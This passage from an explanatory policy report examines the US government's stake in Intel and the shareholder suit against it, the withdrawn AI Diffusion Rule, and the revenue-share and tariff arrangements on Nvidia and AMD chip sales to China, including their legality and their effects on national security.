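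The government's votes could matter in a fight over control of Intel. Suppose a group of investors nominated its own directors and every shareholder voted. With the government's 9 percent of the votes committed to the board, the challengers would need about 55 percent of the remaining votes to win. If the government's shares had no votes, the challengers would need just over half.

The exceptions also let the government vote as it likes on proposals that would break the agreement or make it harder for Intel to carry it out, and on proposals that would end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. A dispute over selling a factory or working with a Chinese partner could conceivably fall under the exception for harm to that relationship.

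Hassett was closer to the truth about management. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and the agreement doesn't let it choose Intel's products or customers. But Trump demanded Tan's resignation before the government owned any shares. Whatever the agreement says about votes, a president can put pressure on Intel through tariffs, export licenses and defense contracts.

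### Did the Commerce Department have the authority?

Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued Lutnick, the Commerce Department and Intel's directors on March 5, 2026, asking the court to cancel the government's shares. The suit is derivative, which means he sues on Intel's behalf and any remedy goes to the company. He filed in a Delaware state court, but the department moved the case to federal court on April 10, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). On May 21 Intel and the department each asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss the case, according to the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026).

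Paisner argues mainly that Congress authorized grants and loan guarantees in the CHIPS Act and never mentioned taking shares in the companies that receive them. The Justice Department, which represents Commerce, replies that the act expressly allows the deal, TechSpot reported. The most useful wording for the government is probably a section that lets the commerce secretary enter into "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate. But a former Pentagon official notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* that Congress has named equity explicitly when it wanted an agency to buy it, as it did for the agencies that finance foreign development and small businesses. When Intel signed the deal, it warned investors that a court or Congress could find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable".

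Paisner also argues that Intel received nothing for its shares, because the government only promised money it already owed. This is true of the $850 million that Intel had earned and claimed by June. It is less clear for the rest, because the deal removed the further milestones Intel had to reach to collect it. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The minutes partly support this, because the directors objected to the terms only "in their current form" and approved a deal two days later. Still, Trump got almost exactly the 10 percent he says he asked for on August 11.

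The December 10 hearing will probably concern the motions to dismiss. If so, it will not settle whether Shapiro's warning amounted to a threat, because at that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true and asks whether it would justify a remedy. Even a ruling against the deal would leave open the hard question of whether Intel could keep the $5.7 billion after taking back its shares.

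### Dilution, pressure and favoritism

Issuing new shares dilutes the existing ones, so an investor who owned 1 percent of Intel before the deal owned about 0.91 percent after it. The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) anticipates a defense the board could offer, that the cash helped pay for factories that benefit every shareholder. The stock has more than doubled since the deal, but that does not prove the board right, because it might have risen just as much if the government had paid the grants under the original contract.

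Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told WIRED that the deal was "straight-up coercion" (quoted in Rosciglione, 2026, *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*). He worries that a company in this position will make decisions based on what pleases politicians instead of what is best for the business. A White House spokesperson had earlier defended the deal as part of Trump's effort to get "the best bargain for the American taxpayer", according to Modern Diplomacy. That may accurately describe the price, but it does not answer the complaint about pressure, because a government that can withhold grants and publicly attack a chief executive should be able to get a good price from almost anyone.

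Critics on the left object that the government has too little control. *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, published by the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars who study economic power, faults the administration for giving up the milestones and then promising to vote with management. This objection is compatible with Lincicome's worry, since the agreement gives the public few formal ways to hold Intel to its plans, while Trump keeps plenty of informal ways to influence the company.

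The risk of favoritism arises because the government is now Intel's regulator, customer and shareholder. Shapiro's remark about customers suggests how favoritism could work. Nvidia, which needs export licenses from the Commerce Department, later bought 214.8 million Intel shares for $5 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had no part in the investment. There were also business reasons for it, including plans to design chips together. But other companies could reasonably wonder whether buying from Intel would help them in Washington.

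In December 2025 Intel chose Robin Colwell, a deputy director of Hassett's NEC, to run its government affairs. Such moves are common in Washington, but this one gave Intel a lobbyist who knew the White House economic staff well. Government ownership could, however, hurt Intel abroad, where it made 76 percent of its sales in 2024. The company warned investors that foreign governments might apply their subsidy laws to it.

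### How much has the government made?

The stake has gained a great deal of value, but much less than it had gained by June 2026. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) gives the prices for June and early November, and TechSpot gives the latest.

| Date | Share price | Value of 433.3 million shares | Gain after subtracting $8.9 billion in grants |
|---|---|---|---|
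| August 22, 2025 | $24.80 | $10.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| June 22, 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | $61.1 billion | $52.2 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion | $15.5 billion |
| November 27, 2026 | $57.40 | $24.9 billion | $16.0 billion |

In the last column, the grants count as the price of the shares, which is how Intel described the deal. Trump instead wrote that the United States "paid nothing for these Shares". On that view, the government owed Intel the $8.9 billion anyway, and the whole $24.9 billion is a gain.

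If the shares were free, Paisner is right that Intel gave them away, and the government's gain came entirely from Intel's other shareholders. If the grants were the price, Intel has a better defense in court, but Trump did not get the shares for nothing. The truth is probably in between, because Intel might have missed some milestones and lost part of the grant money. For example, if Intel would have collected half of the grants without the deal, the deal cost the government about $4.4 billion and the gain is about $20.4 billion. All these figures leave out the share of future cash flow that the government gave up.

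On July 2, 2026, Trump told CNBC that "we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months". The whole stake was worth about $61 billion at its peak ten days earlier, so even the low end of his range holds only if the shares are counted as free. The agreement barred any sale before August 27, 2026, so the government could not have sold at that price. That $61 billion also includes 158.7 million shares that Intel put in escrow, which the government receives in full only if it pays all the Secure Enclave money.

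The fall in Intel's stock since June shows the risk of building a sovereign wealth fund around one company. The stock dropped 29 percent on October 30 alone, after a disappointing forecast, and a broad fund would have lost very little from that drop.

### The stakes that followed

The government had made similar deals before Intel. Earlier in 2025 it had taken a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it block certain decisions, and the Defense Department had agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, Fortune (2025) reported. More deals followed, as Hassett had predicted. The Council on Foreign Relations article puts the total at about 30 in 2026, in industries from nuclear power to critical minerals. The Defense Department has set up a unit to arrange up to $200 billion of such deals.

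The Commerce Department announced in December 2025 that it would invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup developing lasers for chipmaking machines, in return for a stake. xLight's executive chairman, Pat Gelsinger, ran Intel when it won its grants. In July 2026 the department followed with letters of intent for seven chip firms. Such letters usually leave the final terms to a later contract, so they are weaker commitments than the deal Intel signed.

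The former Pentagon official supports government stakes in principle, because private investors may not pay for low-profit factories or mines that the military needs. She wants Congress to decide when agencies may buy shares, and to ban conflicts of interest and political favors. Without such rules, each company must work out for itself what might happen if it refuses to give the government a stake.

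## How did the rules on AI chip exports change, and can the government charge for a license?

The government probably can't charge for an export license directly, and Nvidia's top lawyer says he told the administration so. But it can tax imports, so since January 2026 it has required certain AI chips bound for China to pass through the United States, where it collects a tariff on them. The payments are part of a broader change in which Trump's officials dropped Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports and began approving sales one deal at a time.

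### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. Earlier controls had covered China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule covered advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three groups.

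| Group | Examples | Limit on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close partners | Japan, Taiwan, Britain, Germany | No cap |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | BIS would refuse nearly all licenses |

The rule set the cap at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing speed that the chip tariff later used. One Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

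The exceptions were large. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's allowance. Cloud companies from the top group could also apply for a status that freed them from the country caps. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power inside the top group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep half in the United States. With that status, Microsoft could have built data centers in India even after other buyers had used up India's cap.

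Biden's officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from using Malaysia or the Persian Gulf to get chips they could not buy directly. They also wanted developers to train the most powerful AI systems in the United States and allied countries. The rule offered access to large numbers of chips in return for accepting American security conditions, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could copy them.

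### Why Nvidia and allied governments objected

Nvidia, which stood to lose orders across the middle group, called the rule "misguided" and argued that buyers who reached the cap would turn to Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers would have had few chips to sell them in the short run. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. Nvidia's argument is stronger over a decade, because countries that expect limits on US chips have a reason to help another supplier grow.

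Allied governments objected to their place in the ranking. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, so a data center in Germany could have bought chips freely while one in Poland would have faced a cap. The European Commission protested on the day BIS published the rule.

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that BIS promised a replacement "in the future". BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls.

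The US government then made separate deals with individual buyers. In November 2025, for instance, the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. This approach gives Washington more leverage over each buyer, but other countries can't easily tell how many chips they will be able to get.

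The withdrawal also caused confusion about the rules for Chinese companies abroad. Since 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a license even for chips it keeps in another country. BIS restated this requirement on May 31, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. By then, Chinese AI companies may already have bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licenses through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) traced this opportunity to the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

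### The H20, the MI308 and the 15 percent deal

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the US government tightened its export limits in 2023. The chip does arithmetic at about a seventh of the H100's speed, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025). AMD estimated the year's cost of restrictions on its MI308 chip at about $440 million.

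In mid-July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses. Lutnick tied the reversal to a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Trump said he had asked Huang for 20 percent of the sales and Huang had talked him down to 15. AMD got the same terms. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies.

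Analysts had forecast H20 sales of about $23 billion for 2025, which would have made the government's 15 percent share worth about $3.45 billion. Actual sales under the new licenses were a tiny fraction of that forecast.

| Sales to China | Revenue | 15 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| H20, forecast for 2025 | $23 billion | $3.45 billion |
| H20, sold under the August 2025 licenses | about $60 million | $9 million |
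| MI308, sold in the fourth quarter of 2025 | about $390 million | $58.5 million |
| MI308, expected in the first quarter of 2026 | about $100 million | $15 million |

The last three rows add up to $82.5 million, or 2.4 percent of the forecast, assuming both companies paid. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August 2025 that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, later told Congress that he had told the administration the company would not pay, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026). Most of the money would therefore have had to come from AMD. TrendForce reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the $390 million came from orders Chinese customers had placed "very early in 2025". Those sales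 are therefore weak evidence of demand after the deal.

The Chinese government did much to keep H20 sales down. In July 2025 regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

### The H200 and the route through the United States

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. He called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Huang told House members on December 1, 2026, that Trump had first demanded 50 percent. Huang had suggested 15 percent and accepted 25, according to Cameron's *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026).

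BIS changed its licensing policy to match, effective January 15, 2026. Until then, it had presumed that it would refuse such sales. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions, which the law firm Baker McKenzie and PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* describe:

- The exporter must certify that there is enough supply for American customers.
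- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test the chips there.
- The exporter must verify its customers and give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

The testing condition makes the tariff possible. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia would otherwise have little reason to send the chips to the United States before delivering them to China. Once they enter the country for testing, they are subject to the 25 percent chip tariff. The tariff's exemptions for chips used in the United States don't apply, because these chips go on to China.

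The tariff may bring in less than 25 percent of what the Chinese customer pays, because the value at the border can be lower than the final price. US customs law also often refunds duties on goods that are later exported, so the arrangement raises money only if the government withholds that refund.

### Where H200 sales stand

Few H200s have reached China. Kessler said in mid-July 2026 that deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). Beijing approves imports of the chips case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Each company's American licenses reportedly allow it up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In late August, Nvidia still forecast no data-center revenue from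 China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, including nearly 580,000 H200s. BIS granted the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

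Two days before that disclosure, Kress, by then acting chief executive, said Nvidia would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang returned on November 23 and defended the sales before Congress the next week. It is unclear whether Nvidia has resumed them.

### Is a charge for a license legal?

The Constitution's Export Clause says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern states insisted on it in 1787 because they feared a northern majority would tax their crops. The Supreme Court has applied it strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the charge was based on the value of the cargo instead of the cost of the services shippers used. A 15 percent share of revenue has the same weakness,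 since it is also based on the value of the goods sold.

The government's best reply may be that the Export Clause protects goods leaving an American state, and an H20 chip can go from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China without entering the United States. A court might therefore decide that the government had not taxed an American export.

That reply doesn't help under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs most chip licenses. The act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application, wherever the chips come from. Government lawyers could argue that a share of later sales is not an application fee, but that distinction is hard to maintain if a company must promise the money to get its license.

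Another defense is that the companies volunteered to pay, since nobody forced them to sell in China and a business may give the government money. However, courts are suspicious when the government offers a benefit in exchange for something it has no power to demand. Trump described the 20 percent as his price for approving the sales, which makes the payment sound like a requirement. Teter also testified that he saw no legal basis for the charge. According to Fortune, Nvidia had warned investors in 2025 that a request for a percentage of revenue might expose it to lawsuits.

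The import tariff is easier to defend in court, because it rests on Section 232 and the Export Clause doesn't forbid import duties. A challenger would have to show that it is in effect an export tax, by arguing that BIS requires the chips to enter the United States for testing and that they leave once they pass. That argument is serious, but courts have given presidents wide discretion under Section 232.

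Either case would also need a plaintiff with standing, meaning someone with a concrete injury that a court can remedy. Nvidia or AMD would easily qualify if it had paid, but suing could endanger its next license. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that Huang told House members the demand was unusual, but that Nvidia would comply if the government followed proper procedures and applied the rule to the whole industry.

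Other plaintiffs would have a harder time. Ordinary taxpayers rarely have standing to challenge how the government raises money, and members of Congress usually can't sue just because the executive branch has ignored a law they passed. A rival chipmaker could claim that the deal put it at a disadvantage. A shareholder could sue on the company's behalf, as Richard Paisner did over the Intel stake, but courts tend to defer to directors' business decisions. The 2018 act exempts licensing decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so a plaintiff would probably have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers altogether.

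### Do sales to China help or hurt American security?

Huang argues that selling in China preserves American influence and that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips have to redo part of the work to switch to another maker. If most Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei has less money to improve its chips and fewer users to find faults in its software. Huang puts the market Nvidia has left at about $100 billion a year, and he would benefit from regaining it.

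Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them. He argues that each shipment of chips helps Chinese AI developers catch up. Anthropic competes with those developers, so he has a commercial interest in limiting the sales. Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies.

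The nearly 580,000 H200s approved for Chinese companies have about the same arithmetic speed as 580,000 H100s. That is more than eleven times the cap the Diffusion Rule would have set for an ordinary country in the middle group. Chinese companies would gain a great deal of computing power if Nvidia delivered them all, but the gain so far is small because few have arrived.

The dependence argument also has a problem, because it requires Beijing to let Chinese companies depend on Nvidia. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and have allowed in only small numbers of H200s, while domestic chips have taken over much of the market. Huang can fairly reply that years of American restrictions gave Beijing a reason to limit purchases. But China was subsidizing its chip industry long before the first broad controls on AI chips in 2022, and renewed sales would not necessarily end that effort.

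Charging for export licenses complicates the security case for controls. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, said in 2025 that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." Giving the Treasury a quarter of the price doesn't make a dangerous chip safer to sell, and the government has no security reason to charge for a chip that is already safe enough.

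A defender could say that many chips fall between those extremes, and that a charge discourages some sales while compensating the public for a modest risk. The higher rate on the more powerful H200 fits that idea, but according to Huang, the rate came from his haggling with Trump, not from an estimate of risk. The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. At an assumed value of $30,000 each, the approved H200s would bring in about $4.35 billion in duties. The United States may also find it harder to persuade the Netherlands or Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines for security reasons while it earns money from its own exports.

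### Hassett's remarks and the November rule

On November 29, 2026, Hassett said that Nvidia would need tighter safeguards if its latest chips had reached unauthorized recipients, but did not confirm that China had obtained any. He argued that any loss of the US lead through older chips could be temporary because the technology advances quickly, according to EconoTimes' *Hassett Defends Trump’s Nvidia Intervention Ahead of Huang Hearings* (2026). He added that Nvidia sells the vast majority of its chips in the United States. Officials were then examining Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over the possible smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

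His point about speed applies better to the H200, which is no longer Nvidia's best chip, than to any newer chips that smugglers may have obtained. He also leaves out quantity. A Chinese company with enough older chips can link them to do the work of fewer new ones, although it will use more electricity.

Two weeks before Hassett spoke, the administration had also moved to restrict Chinese developers' remote access to AI chips outside China. A developer can, for example, rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, companies need a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

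Chinese developers seem to rely heavily on such rentals. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). Enforcement will be difficult because a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary in a third country, and BIS must rely largely on data-center operators to find out who is really using the chips.
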